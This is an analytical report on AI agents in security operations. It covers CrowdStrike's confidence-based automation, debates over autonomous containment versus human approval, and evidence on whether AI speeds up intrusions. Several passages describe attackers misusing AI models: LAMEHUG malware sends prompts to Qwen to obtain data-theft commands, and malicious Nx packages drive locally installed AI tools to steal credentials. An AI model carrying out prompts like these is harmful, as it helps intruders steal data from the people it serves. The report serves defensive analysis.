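| False positive, 95 or more | Ordinary laptop | Close the alert and keep a record | None |
| True positive, 90 or more | Ordinary employee's account | End all sessions and reset the login | None |
| True positive, 90 or more | Ordinary laptop | Isolate it from the network | Analyst by day, none at night |
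| True positive, any confidence | Administrator's account or domain controller | Prepare the response but don't run it | Manager on call |
| Any other result, or no verdict | Any | Send the case to an analyst | Analyst decides |

Maria has an ordinary account and the verdict has a confidence of 91, so the workflow acts without human approval. CrowdStrike's marketplace offers ready-made actions for revoking sessions and for resetting passwords and authentication factors. At a confidence of 88, the case would wait for an analyst while the download continued. If Maria were an administrator, the case would wait for a manager.

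Ending the session may not stop the thief at once. *Revoke User Sign In Sessions*, documentation from the login provider Okta, describes a possible delay of a few minutes with accounts in Microsoft's directory. Ending the session also doesn't recover files that have already left the company. The choice of action matters as much as the threshold, because isolating Maria's laptop would leave the thief's session running.

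Confidence thresholds can give customers less control than they appear to. In Khanna and colleagues' tests, scores tended to be either very high or very low, and the medium and low thresholds sometimes selected exactly the same alerts.

Yovanovich's tests are only one user's experience, but they show how such a workflow can fail in daily use. When the format of an agent's input or output changed, existing workflows kept running an old version of the agent, with no on-screen warning. A team could therefore correct an agent's instructions while the uncorrected version kept handling live alerts. Spending limits caused a different problem. A cheap, short run recommended blocking cmd.exe, a standard part of Windows, on every machine, while longer runs warned against it.

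Yovanovich therefore recommends that the agent only return a verdict and that a fixed workflow take the action, so the team can later see exactly why an alert was closed. An empty or unreadable answer should always go to a person. CrowdStrike provides logs, permissions, spending caps and a way to stop an agent mid-task, but customers still have to write sensible rules. In the European Union, their managers may be held responsible for those rules, because the NIS2 cybersecurity law makes management liable for the measures it approves, according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike unveils coordinated multi-agent investigations across five domains*.

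### Agentic MDR

On 24 March, CrowdStrike (2026) launched Agentic MDR for organizations that would rather leave these choices to a provider. Falcon Complete analysts build agents for their repetitive work and run them on customers' cases. According to CrowdStrike, the analysts decide where automation applies, check response actions and keep authority over new or serious threats. CrowdStrike says it includes all this in the existing service at no extra charge. In the invented case, CrowdStrike's analysts would choose when to end Maria's session automatically, within the authority her employer had given them.

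CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete* data sheet advertises "autonomous execution" but also describes human authority as central to every outcome. Both can be true if analysts approve certain kinds of action in advance and examine individual cases only when they are unusual or serious. Human authority over routine cases would then mean that a person wrote the rule, even if nobody looked at the alert.

Agentic MDR also supplies training material for the products that other customers run themselves. Falcon Complete built and uses the specialist agents in the coordinated investigations, and its analysts' decisions help correct those agents. CrowdStrike says these analysts recognize behavior that automated detection misses, such as lateral movement disguised as administrative work.

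As automation spreads, analysts triage fewer alerts and so produce fewer decisions to train on. BizTech (2026) reports that CrowdStrike is working on a remedy it calls "human on the loop", in which an analyst and an agent work on the same detection in parallel. If the analyst doesn't see the agent's verdict first, the analyst's answer can serve as both new training data and a check on the agent, though the agent saves no labor on those detections.

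### SafeMind

In September, CrowdStrike launched its SafeMind models, Red Tempest for attack and Blue Solano for defense. The company trained them on its sensor telemetry, threat intelligence, annotations from Falcon Complete and fifteen years of incident response work. Each model runs inside a harness, which CrowdStrike defines as the software layer that gives a model context, memory, tools and permissions.

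The two work against each other in a digital copy of a network, where an attack can't harm the real one. NVIDIA (2026), which helped to build SafeMind, describes a test in a simulation of its own network. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacking side uses three sub-agents, called Recon, Assault and Compromise, to carry out attacks on the copy.
2. The defending side watches the copy through Falcon sensors and drafts new detection rules.
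3. It validates the drafts and promotes those that pass, so that they can block the attack.
4. The attacker tries again. Villamil reports that the cycle repeats until no attack paths remain.

In the invented case, Red Tempest might steal a session token in the copy and use it to download files. Blue Solano could respond with a rule that raises a detection whenever a session moves to an unknown device during a large download. If that rule reached the real network before the thief did, the case would start with a better detection at the third step. But the copy would have to include the file storage service, which runs on another company's servers and may be hard to reproduce.

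When the cycle ends, Red Tempest has found no further way through the copy. A different attacker might find one, and the real network may have changed since the company made the copy. False alarms are even harder to test for, because the copy must also simulate the habits of real employees, who travel, replace their phones and download whole folders at the end of a quarter. Unless it does this well, a rule that works perfectly in the copy could overwhelm the real SOC with alerts.

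### What customers could buy

By September 2026, CrowdStrike was presenting finished products, previews and plans as parts of a single system. Their status differed considerably:

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Charlotte AI triage | Available since February 2025 |
| Custom agents in AgentWorks, run through Fusion SOAR workflows | In use by summer 2026 |
| Agentic MDR | Launched in March 2026 for Falcon Complete customers |
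| Customers' own choice of AI model, and connections to other vendors' agents | Generally available at the September launch |
| Coordinated investigations, certified pipelines, detection inside pipelines, and the single workspace for automation | Public preview at the September launch |
| Step-by-step reasoning in triage | Research published in July 2026 |
| SafeMind | One capability on sale, the rest forthcoming |
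| A continuously updated digital copy of a whole enterprise in Enterprise Graph | Long-term goal stated in January 2026 |

Some of the previews may have changed status soon afterward. CrowdStrike updated the September announcement on the 18th "to reflect changes in feature availability", according to Brandon Benke's author page on the company's blog.

Accounts conflict on whether SafeMind is already part of Falcon. NVIDIA wrote that it "ships natively" in Falcon, while CrowdStrike wrote in its launch release that it "will operate" there. The CrowdStrike lab that developed SafeMind lists one initial commercial offering on its page, a consulting service called Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience, in which Red Tempest reviews the code of a customer's applications for vulnerabilities. The lab describes Blue Solano only as a foundation for future products and services. By that account, customers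 could buy Red Tempest's code review but not yet the contest between the two models that CrowdStrike had presented on stage.

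## Other positions: full autonomy, human approval, and ordinary controls first

CrowdStrike leaves each customer to decide how much its agents may do alone. Others in the field think there is one right answer. Some would let software contain nearly every attack without asking anyone, because any human step makes the response too slow. Others want a person to decide on every action that could do serious harm. A third group would first spend money on controls that stop an intruder at any speed. Many advocates of these positions sell products that fit their answer.

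### Full autonomy

Curt Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells AI agents that contain attacks and clean up after them. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) urges defenders to "take AI off the leash". He thinks defenders who wait for approval will always be behind, because attackers don't wait. He admits that outcomes "won't always be perfect" but expects defenders to come out ahead. He also objects to playbooks, because they can take months to write and be obsolete by the time they're finished.

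SecurityWeek's *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense* describes how Sevii's agents deal with a compromised laptop:

1. They search the records to confirm that the alert is genuine.
2. They isolate the laptop, disable the employee's account, end its sessions and force a password reset.
3. They connect to the laptop and remove whatever the attacker installed.
4. They lift the isolation, watch for odd behavior, and hand the laptop back.

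The whole sequence takes two to fifteen minutes. SecurityWeek reports that the average AI attack takes fifteen minutes and the fastest thirty seconds, but doesn't say who measured this. By those figures, the agents would often finish too late. But the second step stops the spread, so the time taken to reach it matters more than the total. The article doesn't give that time.

Aubley also writes that attackers still get a 241-day head start on average. A delay that long suggests nobody noticed the intrusion. Human approval usually takes minutes or hours, so removing it would hardly change the figure.

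Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident response company Mandiant, is building a new company, Armadin, on the same idea. He told the Wall Street Journal that "you can't have a human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each action before the software takes it. In *Speed Is a Trap*, Berrey (2025) quotes Mandia and disagrees, calling full autonomy a path to corporate catastrophe. Berrey does concede that people can't triage alerts at machine speed.

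Larger companies make related arguments. David Bianco, a researcher at Cisco Talos, argues in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* that detecting and responding is no longer a viable strategy if an attack takes minutes and the response depends on human analysts. Talos is Cisco's threat research arm, and Cisco also sells the Splunk SIEM.

Darktrace sells software that learns a network's normal activity and reacts to departures from it. Its paper *Mythos vs Ethos* argues that defense cannot be organized around patching when attackers may exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. It says defenders should instead act "while uncertainty remains" and push suspicious activity back toward its usual pattern. This is a good answer to the worry about mistakes, because a small restriction does little harm if the alert is false. In the invented case where a thief used Maria's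 stolen session token to download 4,000 files, the software could limit her account to its usual rate of downloads and leave her logged in.

Rik Ferguson has the most developed version. He is vice president of security intelligence at Forescout, which sells tools for finding and controlling the devices on a network. Security teams have long planned on the principle of "assume breach", which means expecting that some attacker will get in. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, wants them to plan also for attacks and defenses that act on their own. According to Forescout's *Frontier Models Prompt Need for New AI Security Framework*, he sets four conditions for trusting a defensive system to do so:

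- Context: the system has information on what the affected machine does and what depends on it.
- Constraint: it acts only within limits that depend on the type of machine, the environment and the risk.
- Reversibility: people can undo an action as quickly as the system took it.
- Transparency: people can see why the system acted.

Ending Maria's session meets the third condition easily, since she can log in again within a minute. Disconnecting a domain controller is harder to justify. Staff can reconnect it quickly, but the company can't recover the hours when nobody could log in.

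Aubley and Ferguson both object to case-by-case approval, but they still want people to set rules beforehand for the software to apply. Sevii's customers still approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems, and Ferguson's definition has software acting "within human-governed boundaries". Aubley calls for a response "without a human in the loop", but he also describes the systems as human-guided.

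Their best argument is about the quality of that approval. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, which lays out the same four conditions, calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability". If an analyst has ten seconds for each of two hundred requests and approves them all, human oversight still causes delay but gives the company almost no protection.

### Human approval

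*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that automated tools suit attackers because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such clear sign of success, and it happens on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business as surely as an intruder could. Chismon concludes that a person must judge every action and take responsibility for it. He added that some directors would consider a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's IT hardly better than an attack with the same result.

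Chismon doesn't rule out automation. The NCSC suggests judging each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent that rewrites a hospital's firewall rules carries a lot of risk by these criteria. Chismon would start with an agent that carries little risk on any of the five, such as one that summarizes threat intelligence for an analyst.

The NCSC is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield. According to Computer Weekly, its agents would not necessarily need human intervention to find weaknesses and defend against them. That sounds closer to Aubley's position than to Chismon's, but the plan and Chismon's position may differ only in timing. Chismon calls safe autonomous action an unsolved problem, and the agency is preparing a research agenda on it.

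A fast response is also no help if the verdict is wrong. Mario Vuksan, co-founder of the malware analysis company ReversingLabs, argues in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (2026) that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence, and offers four tests for agents before they close alerts. His example is the 2023 3CX breach, in which attackers hid malware in a genuine update of 3CX's business phone software. The update came from 3CX with a valid signature, so the evidence that normally clears a program made the malware look safe. An agent that checked only the source and signature could have dismissed the alert within seconds.

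Analysts who advise corporate buyers are skeptical too. Eric Ahlm and Jeremy D'Hoinne of Gartner wrote in October 2025, in a note distributed by the security vendor Sangfor, that AI agents in the SOC do not replace human operators and that their claimed benefits are "mostly unproven". They warn that agents can invent facts and that it is unclear how much supervision they need. Time that staff spend checking agents reduces the time the agents save. The analysts advise buyers to sign only one-year contracts and not to tie the purchase to staff cuts. In June 2026, Gartner still put the share of potential buyers using such agents at 1% to 5%, according to *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI.

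Forrester's Allie Mellen was blunter in 2022, arguing in *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* that attackers break rules while automation can only follow them. A playbook written for malicious files that arrive in phishing emails does nothing when a file arrives some other way. Part of this argument is now outdated because an AI agent can choose its next step. Her claim that technology lacks human ingenuity is also harder to defend. Forescout reports that 93% of the AI models its researchers tested in 2025 failed at developing exploits, but that half of those tested in 2026 could write working ones on their own.

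By August 2026 Mellen had a different objection. Vectra AI quotes Mellen as saying it is hard to trust a technology that "won't always answer in the same way". If an agent can clear an alert on one run and escalate it on the next, a single successful test proves little, and an auditor may be unable to reproduce the decision.

Some sellers of these agents also accept that buyers need more than speed. Brett Candon, a vice president at Dropzone AI, whose agents investigate alerts, writes in *Building Trust in AI SOC Analyst Solutions* (2026) that British and European buyers need clear answers on where their data goes, who can access it and who is accountable.

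Several positions fall between Aubley's and Chismon's. The Information Security Forum's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* makes human approval the default but accepts automatic containment in the first seconds of an attack, followed by an explicit handover to people. On the podcast KBKast (2026), Sean Duca, chief executive of the start-up getsoteria.ai, treats confidence and permission as separate requirements. An agent might be nearly certain that an intruder controls a domain controller and still have no authority to disconnect it. His system must also maintain 85% agreement, and it hands work back to a person when something fails.

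### How far security teams trust AI

Most security teams still keep a person involved. In a Darktrace survey, 14% of security professionals said the AI in their SOC could take some remediation actions alone, 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Darktrace's *Chapter 3* shows that 18% of executives thought their AI could take some actions alone, compared with 9% of security architects and 9% of threat analysts. A survey of mostly executives may therefore overstate how much AI acts alone.

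The Cloud Security Alliance says 86% of respondents don't allow even small remediation actions without human oversight. This slightly overstates the result, because the 86% includes people who answered "not sure".

Prophet Security, which sells an AI product for SOCs, gives a higher figure for autonomy than Darktrace in its *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026). Among teams that already run AI in the SOC, 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out, and 30% let it carry out low-risk actions itself. According to Vectra AI, another 13% also allow medium-risk actions, and 13% limit the AI to reading and triage. These shares add up to 100%, so 43% allow at least some action without approval, about three times Darktrace's figure. Much of the gap may come from who answered, since Prophet's percentages cover only the 40% of its 250 respondents who ran AI in their SOC, or about a hundred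 teams.

In the same survey, 57% had a person review every verdict before closing the case. That is compatible with automatic containment, since software can isolate a laptop at once and leave the case open until an analyst reviews it. People arguing about a "human in the loop" often confuse this review with human approval before containment.

Teams have reasons for their caution. Only 30% of respondents in Prophet's survey said the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least 90% of the time. Rapid7, another security vendor, found that 41% worried about relying on AI too much, for example by deferring to it when an experienced analyst would have caught a mistake. According to Vectra AI, engineers from a large online platform said at the Black Hat conference in 2026 that they had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy" for a more limited design.

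Better explanations may not be enough to persuade security teams to give AI more autonomy. In Darktrace's *How to Evaluate AI Vendors*, 74% of respondents say they are limiting autonomy until AI explains itself better, yet 89% say they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps they can read the explanation but don't know whether to believe it. Torq, which sells SOC automation, reports a similar gap in *AI Security and Trust*. Of the security leaders it surveyed, 97% were confident that AI could handle triage but only 35% used it for that, and 92% named something that reduces their trust in AI.

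Those who favor human approval also have to account for the alerts that no human sees. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert. Dropzone sells a remedy, so the 55% figure deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, alerts will often go uninvestigated unless AI investigates them. That is a strong argument for letting AI investigate alerts but a weaker one for letting it disable accounts.

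### Ordinary controls first

Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the industry is trying to match the speed of attacks when it could avoid the need to. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), published on his website, he rejects the claims that AI has brought attacks to machine speed and that only AI can stop them. Automated attacks are decades old. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes, too fast for any SOC to respond one machine at a time. But Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and the worm could not infect patched machines.

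If the path to a second system is blocked, the intruder can't break out along it, so the defender has no deadline to meet there.

Hutchins illustrates this with a common way for ransomware groups to spread:

1. An intruder takes over one employee's computer.
2. A support technician logs in to it remotely with a privileged account.
3. Windows keeps a scrambled form of the technician's password, called a hash, in memory.
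4. The intruder copies the hash and logs in to other machines with it. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so the intruder doesn't have to unscramble it.

EDR can raise an alert at the fourth step, but defenders then have to respond before the intruder gets further. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, prevents that step by keeping the hash in a protected area that the intruder can't read. Technicians can also use accounts with fewer privileges. LAPS, another Windows feature, gives each machine a different local administrator password, so a hash from one computer won't open the rest. Firewall rules can also stop employees' computers from connecting to each other, which they rarely need to do.

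The same reasoning applies to Maria's case, though it doesn't involve a second machine. If her employer let only company-managed devices open the file storage, the service could block the thief's rented server even with a valid token. The download would never start, so the company wouldn't need a verdict at 91% confidence.

Controls like these also protect a company against getting slower relative to its attackers. Suppose that controls block a share *p* of intrusions and that the SOC stops a share *r* of the rest. Then:

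**share of intrusions that succeed = (1 − p) × (1 − r)**

Suppose one company has good controls and a mediocre SOC (*p* = 80%, *r* = 50%), while another has no controls and an excellent SOC (*p* = 0%, *r* = 90%). In both, 10% of intrusions succeed. If attackers become too fast for any response, *r* falls to zero, and the share of intrusions that succeed rises to 20% at the first company and 100% at the second. Real numbers would be less tidy, partly because intruders who get past good controls are probably more skilled than average and harder for the SOC to stop.

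Hutchins also thinks AI vendors are speeding up the wrong part of the response. In many organizations, the SOC can declare an incident but other departments decide what to do. If those departments take 30 minutes to decide, an intruder with the average breakout time of 29 minutes reaches other systems first, even if the AI triaged the alert in a millisecond.

Hutchins accepts automatic containment for alerts that are rarely false, including those for copied credentials. He would isolate the computer and lock the account at once, because "you can't un-ransom a network". Ordinary EDR rules can already do this. He is as willing as Aubley to act without approval in such cases, but he sees no need for generative AI.

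Closing the paths is the hard part, and Hutchins acknowledges that companies see the work as slow, expensive and disruptive. An old application may stop working when someone removes a privilege, and an intruder needs only one forgotten path. Darktrace's point about undisclosed flaws also has some merit, since companies can't install a patch that doesn't exist. Hutchins answers that an intruder who gets in through such a flaw still lands on systems the defender controls and has to take further steps there, which the defender can block or detect.

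Official advice in Britain leans toward his side. Martin reports Chismon's warning that organizations cannot wait for AI agents to protect them and should keep improving their security "the traditional way". In a June 2026 post quoted in Verik's *The Architecture That Was Named*, the NCSC cautioned that AI "won't compensate for weak security foundations". MalwareTech notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended regular updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging after testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on a simulated company network.

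Defenders can put ordinary controls first and still use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists system hardening among the jobs that AI can speed up. An agent that finds forgotten administrator accounts does the work Hutchins wants done, and it doesn't have to act within seconds to stop an intruder.

Governments have said more about how to secure AI agents than about which SOC decisions to give them. Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* summarizes eight practices that the NCSC agreed with its American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. One is to give an agent only the access it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The NCSC also recommends human oversight, logging and an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The rule on access is hard to apply to a defensive agent, because an agent that can contain any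 intrusion needs authority over many machines and accounts.

Practitioners also seem to favor familiar measures. In a survey described in Kiteworks' *2026 Survey* (2026), they ranked behavioral detection, staff training, human review and zero trust (checking every access request, even from inside the network) above specialized AI tools for stopping AI-enabled threats. The ranking reflects practitioners' opinions and may not match how well the measures work.

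### Where CrowdStrike stands

CrowdStrike agrees with part of each position. Kurtz, like Aubley, said that defenders have no time at all. CrowdStrike also has a business link to Sevii, which won a place in the 2026 start-up accelerator that CrowdStrike runs with AWS and NVIDIA, according to Carahsoft's *Meet the World’s First Level 5 Autonomous Defense & Remediation Platform*. But CrowdStrike's triage agent takes no response action by default, which should suit Chismon. Much of the February report's advice on login security, restricted privileges, segmentation and patching is also close to Hutchins's position.

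Configurable autonomy is a sensible design for customers with different risks. It also lets CrowdStrike sell to both cautious and bold customers, but leaves them with the hardest decision, which is how much autonomy to allow. CrowdStrike and Hutchins disagree mainly about what to buy first, a choice a company has to make if it can afford only AI agents or ordinary controls this year. The February report lists agents alongside the controls and says organizations "must" have them, whereas Hutchins would finish the controls before buying agents.

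### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many interrupted working days a company should accept to prevent one ransomware attack. The rest comes down to five questions of fact:

1. Has AI made intrusions faster? Bianco and Aubley build their case on attackers who use it. Hutchins sees little evidence that it explains the fall in breakout times.
2. How accurate and fast is AI at triage and investigation? Vuksan and Mellen want proof before agents close alerts, while Aubley thinks the greater risk lies in waiting.
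3. Does automatic containment limit damage, after subtracting the harm it does by mistake? Chismon's case depends on those mistakes being costly, and Ferguson's on people being able to reverse them quickly.
4. Can attackers turn defensive AI against its owner? The more an agent may do without approval, the more an intruder gains by controlling it.
5. Does AI help attackers or defenders more? Chismon says attackers can use it more freely for now. CrowdStrike's Meyers thinks it could reverse the defender's old disadvantage.

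## Whether AI explains the faster intrusions

A security operations center with 29 minutes to stop an intruder faces the same deadline whether or not AI made the intruder faster, but the cause matters more for planning. If AI is the reason, breakout times should keep falling as models improve, and a company that can stop intruders in time today may not be able to next year. If intruders are fast because they start with an administrator's password, a company can slow them down again by protecting those passwords better.

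Meyers pointed to AI in CrowdStrike's February press release, calling breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed" and saying that AI is "compressing the time between intent and execution". But the time between intent and execution includes work that attackers do before they get in, such as choosing a victim and writing a phishing message. Breakout time starts only once they are in, so AI could make the preparation much faster without changing the 29-minute breakout time.

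### Five years of averages

CrowdStrike gives these average breakout times for criminal intrusions:

| Year | Average | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14 minutes (−14%) |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −22 minutes (−26%) |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −14 minutes (−23%) |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −19 minutes (−40%) |

The last drop is the one that CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed. Speed is the inverse of time, so the same drop gives two percentages:

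**increase in speed = 48 / 29 − 1 ≈ 0.655**

**reduction in time = 1 − 29 / 48 ≈ 0.40**

Both are correct, but a reader who takes 65% off 48 minutes will expect a breakout time of 17 minutes.

The decline began before generative AI, meaning models that write text and code, was in wide use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so almost all of the drop from 98 minutes to 84 came earlier. The largest drop in minutes came in 2023, but the 2025 drop was the largest in percentage terms and most needs an explanation.

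From 2021 to 2024 the average fell by about 21% a year. Another year at that rate would have brought it to 38 minutes. On this rough calculation, 10 minutes of the 19-minute drop in 2025 continue the earlier trend and 9 go beyond it. The 9 minutes are only a starting point for estimating AI's effect, because three yearly changes are weak evidence of a trend and AI may have contributed to the later ones.

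### What the average hides

CrowdStrike publishes the average and the fastest case for 2025, but not the median, the spread or the number of intrusions behind each year's figure.

The number of intrusions CrowdStrike timed matters because one slow case can distort an average. Among 100 intrusions, one that took 24 hours adds more than 14 minutes to the average. If CrowdStrike timed only a hundred or so a year, two such cases in 2024 and none in 2025 could account for the whole drop. Among ten thousand intrusions, they would make no visible difference.

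The average can also fall because the mix of attackers changes. Suppose one kind of intruder always takes 15 minutes to break out and every other kind takes an hour. If the fast kind grows from 27% of cases to 69%, the average falls from 48 minutes to 29, although no intruder has become faster.

The mix of entry methods changed in 2025. CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw 134% more intrusions that began with a deceptive phone call than in 2024. A caller who talks an employee into opening a remote-help session immediately gets a working connection to a computer where the employee is already logged in. The median time for each entry method would show whether these calls lowered the average.

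### The 89% figure

CrowdStrike's other main evidence is an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", its label for groups known to use AI somewhere in their operations. The label applies to a group rather than to each attack, so the count includes attacks in which nobody used AI.

PUNK SPIDER, the busiest ransomware group in CrowdStrike's data, has run scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. It has probably also used scripts from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to shut down databases and destroy evidence. CrowdStrike observed 198 intrusions by the group in 2025, up 134%, which implies about 85 the year before. The company's chart of AI threats also shows a 134% rise, so CrowdStrike apparently counts all 113 additional intrusions toward the total, whether or not PUNK SPIDER ran an AI-written script in each.

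AI may have helped the group attack more often. Attacking more often could also make a group more likely to be labeled as using AI, because 198 attacks leave more evidence than five, and investigators are then more likely to find an AI-written script.

Even if AI caused the whole rise, the figure measures the number of attacks, not their speed. It also covers different attackers from the average breakout time, which is for criminals only. The AI-enabled groups include FANCY BEAR, which is linked to Russia, and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity doubled in 2025, but faster breakout has little to do with that increase, because the company gives a fake employee a laptop and a login.

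In August, CrowdStrike restated the finding, saying that activity surged "as attackers used AI to scale operations". That wording presents AI as the cause of the surge, which the count can't establish.

### How attackers used AI in 2025

In the foreword to the February report, Kurtz writes that AI shortened "the time from initial access to impact". CrowdStrike's analysts are more cautious in the chapter on AI, writing that AI's current impact "primarily enhances established tactics, techniques, and procedures". Both statements can be true, because an intruder can carry out an old technique faster, but the chapter gives no timings to show that AI sped up intrusions.

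The 2026 Global Threat Report's most detailed case is LAMEHUG, malware that FANCY BEAR used against Ukrainian government bodies in mid-2025. LAMEHUG carried written prompts, which it sent through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, to get the commands that malware ordinarily carries in its own code. It used one prompt to get commands for recording details of the computer, its network and its accounts, and another to get commands for copying office documents, PDFs and text files into a folder. The malware then sent the copied files to the attackers.

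This may have helped the malware hide, because a scanner that searches files for suspicious commands would not find any. It probably didn't save time, since malware with built-in commands doesn't have to wait for a model to answer. The attackers had also chosen settings that made the model's answers predictable, so they gained little flexibility. CrowdStrike found no meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware and judged that FANCY BEAR was experimenting.

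AI also caused some attackers trouble, because less skilled criminals often missed errors in its output. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that CrowdStrike traced to templates from WormGPT, a model without the usual safeguards. CrowdStrike's analysts wrote that people still had to check AI output, and that attackers had not adopted agent-run operations at scale.

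One exception came in August 2025, when an unidentified attacker planted malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, in the npm library. The code used AI tools already installed on developers' computers, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded at more than 90 customers. However, the attacker could get what they wanted from the first machine and had no need to break out to others.

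Attackers could have shortened breakout times by using AI for more ordinary tasks. An intruder on an unfamiliar server can ask a chatbot which command lists the administrators, or what an error message means, instead of searching for several minutes. In its August report, CrowdStrike says attackers most commonly use AI to generate malicious code and commands, and that this lets some of them reach their objectives faster.

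Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex parts of their operations, including this stage. The detailed analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), matches the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques. Everyone in the sample used AI, so the study can't measure how fast similar attackers work without it.

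### What other investigators timed

Four other companies that investigate intrusions published timings for 2025. Feminella and Keyes (2026), in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, report those of the security company ReliaQuest. The others are in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), an annual study of Active Adversaries by Sophos (2026), and the findings of Google's incident response company Mandiant, summarized by Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. Most of their clocks stop at a different event from CrowdStrike's:

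| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Initial access | Lateral movement | 29 minutes (average) | 48 minutes (2024) |
| Feminella and Keyes | Initial access | Lateral movement | 34 minutes (average) | 48 minutes (2024) |
| Palo Alto Networks | Initial access | Data leaves the network | 72 minutes (fastest quarter) | 285 minutes (a year earlier) |
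| Sophos | Intruder is inside | Intruder reaches the Active Directory server, which manages accounts | 3.4 hours | Slower |
| Kutscher | Initial access | A second criminal group takes over | 22 seconds (median) | Over 8 hours (2022) |

ReliaQuest offers the best check on CrowdStrike's figure because both companies measure the time from initial access to lateral movement. ReliaQuest's 34-minute average makes CrowdStrike's 29 minutes look credible. But ReliaQuest's average fell by 29%, from 48 minutes, which is only a little more than the drops CrowdStrike recorded in 2023 and 2024. ReliaQuest's figures therefore give much less reason than CrowdStrike's to look for a special explanation for 2025.

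Feminella and Keyes write that the speed "is driven by initial access". In 47% of ReliaQuest's incidents, the intruder had high privileges from the beginning and didn't have to gain them. The Lynx intruder, for example, had a domain administrator's account within minutes. Yet in its press release, ReliaQuest (2026) attributes the speed to "AI and automation tools" and says that 80% of the ransomware groups it analyzed use one or both. Criminals have automated attacks with ordinary scripts for decades, so that figure doesn't show how many use AI.

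Mandiant recorded a far larger change than any in CrowdStrike's series, and attributed it to a better division of labor among criminals rather than to AI. Some criminals specialize in getting into networks and leave the ransomware to others. The time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from eight hours to 22 seconds. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, where a buyer might take hours to appear. According to Mandiant, more of these criminals now work directly with the second group and install its preferred malware during the first infection, so the second group can start as soon as it connects. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the hand-off time has fallen steadily since 2023.

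The same change probably shortens some breakout times. If the first group has already installed the tools for moving between machines, the second group doesn't have to spend 20 minutes setting them up.

Palo Alto Networks does credit AI for faster data theft, citing its use in reconnaissance, phishing, scripting and the attack itself. But the 72-minute figure covers only the fastest quarter of intrusions, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Palo Alto Networks also found that extortion by encryption had declined 15%, as more attackers went straight to stealing data. The figure measures the time until data is stolen, and attackers who skip the preparations for ransomware reach the data sooner. Part of the fall from 285 minutes may therefore come from the shift away from encryption.

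Sophos found no evidence of a major AI-driven transformation in attacks across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, though it did find that AI had made phishing faster and more polished. It attributed the intrusions to stolen or guessed passwords, often at companies that didn't ask for a second proof of identity. Kutscher similarly writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI".

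Verizon sounds more certain, saying in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours". The claim accompanies a finding that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, so it probably concerns how soon attackers exploit a flaw rather than how they move after entry. Verizon (2026) also says that its data comes from 2025, before the latest AI models.

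Better defense may also explain some of the fall in average breakout time, because the average leaves out intruders caught on the first machine, and slower intruders are more likely to be caught there. Kutscher reports that victims were first to detect the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43%. Sophos says that intruders now stay a median of three days before detection, partly because defenders react faster. Mandiant's median stay rose from 11 days to 14, because it investigated many long-running espionage and North Korean worker cases.

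### What changed in 2026

By July 2026, Sophos had for the first time seen attackers actively use AI as "an operational force multiplier", its technology chief, John Peterson, said in a separate report on AI (Sophos, 2026). He said the techniques were familiar but "what has changed is the clock", referring to how fast attackers developed, tested and revised their tools. Attackers can do this work before they enter a victim's network.

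CrowdStrike's August findings are less direct evidence of AI's role than they first appear. CrowdStrike lists them in a press release that describes AI as embedded across modern attacks. One is the 88% figure for exploitation within 48 hours of the release of public attack code. Attackers who can use published, working code have little left to develop, so they may not need AI to move that quickly.

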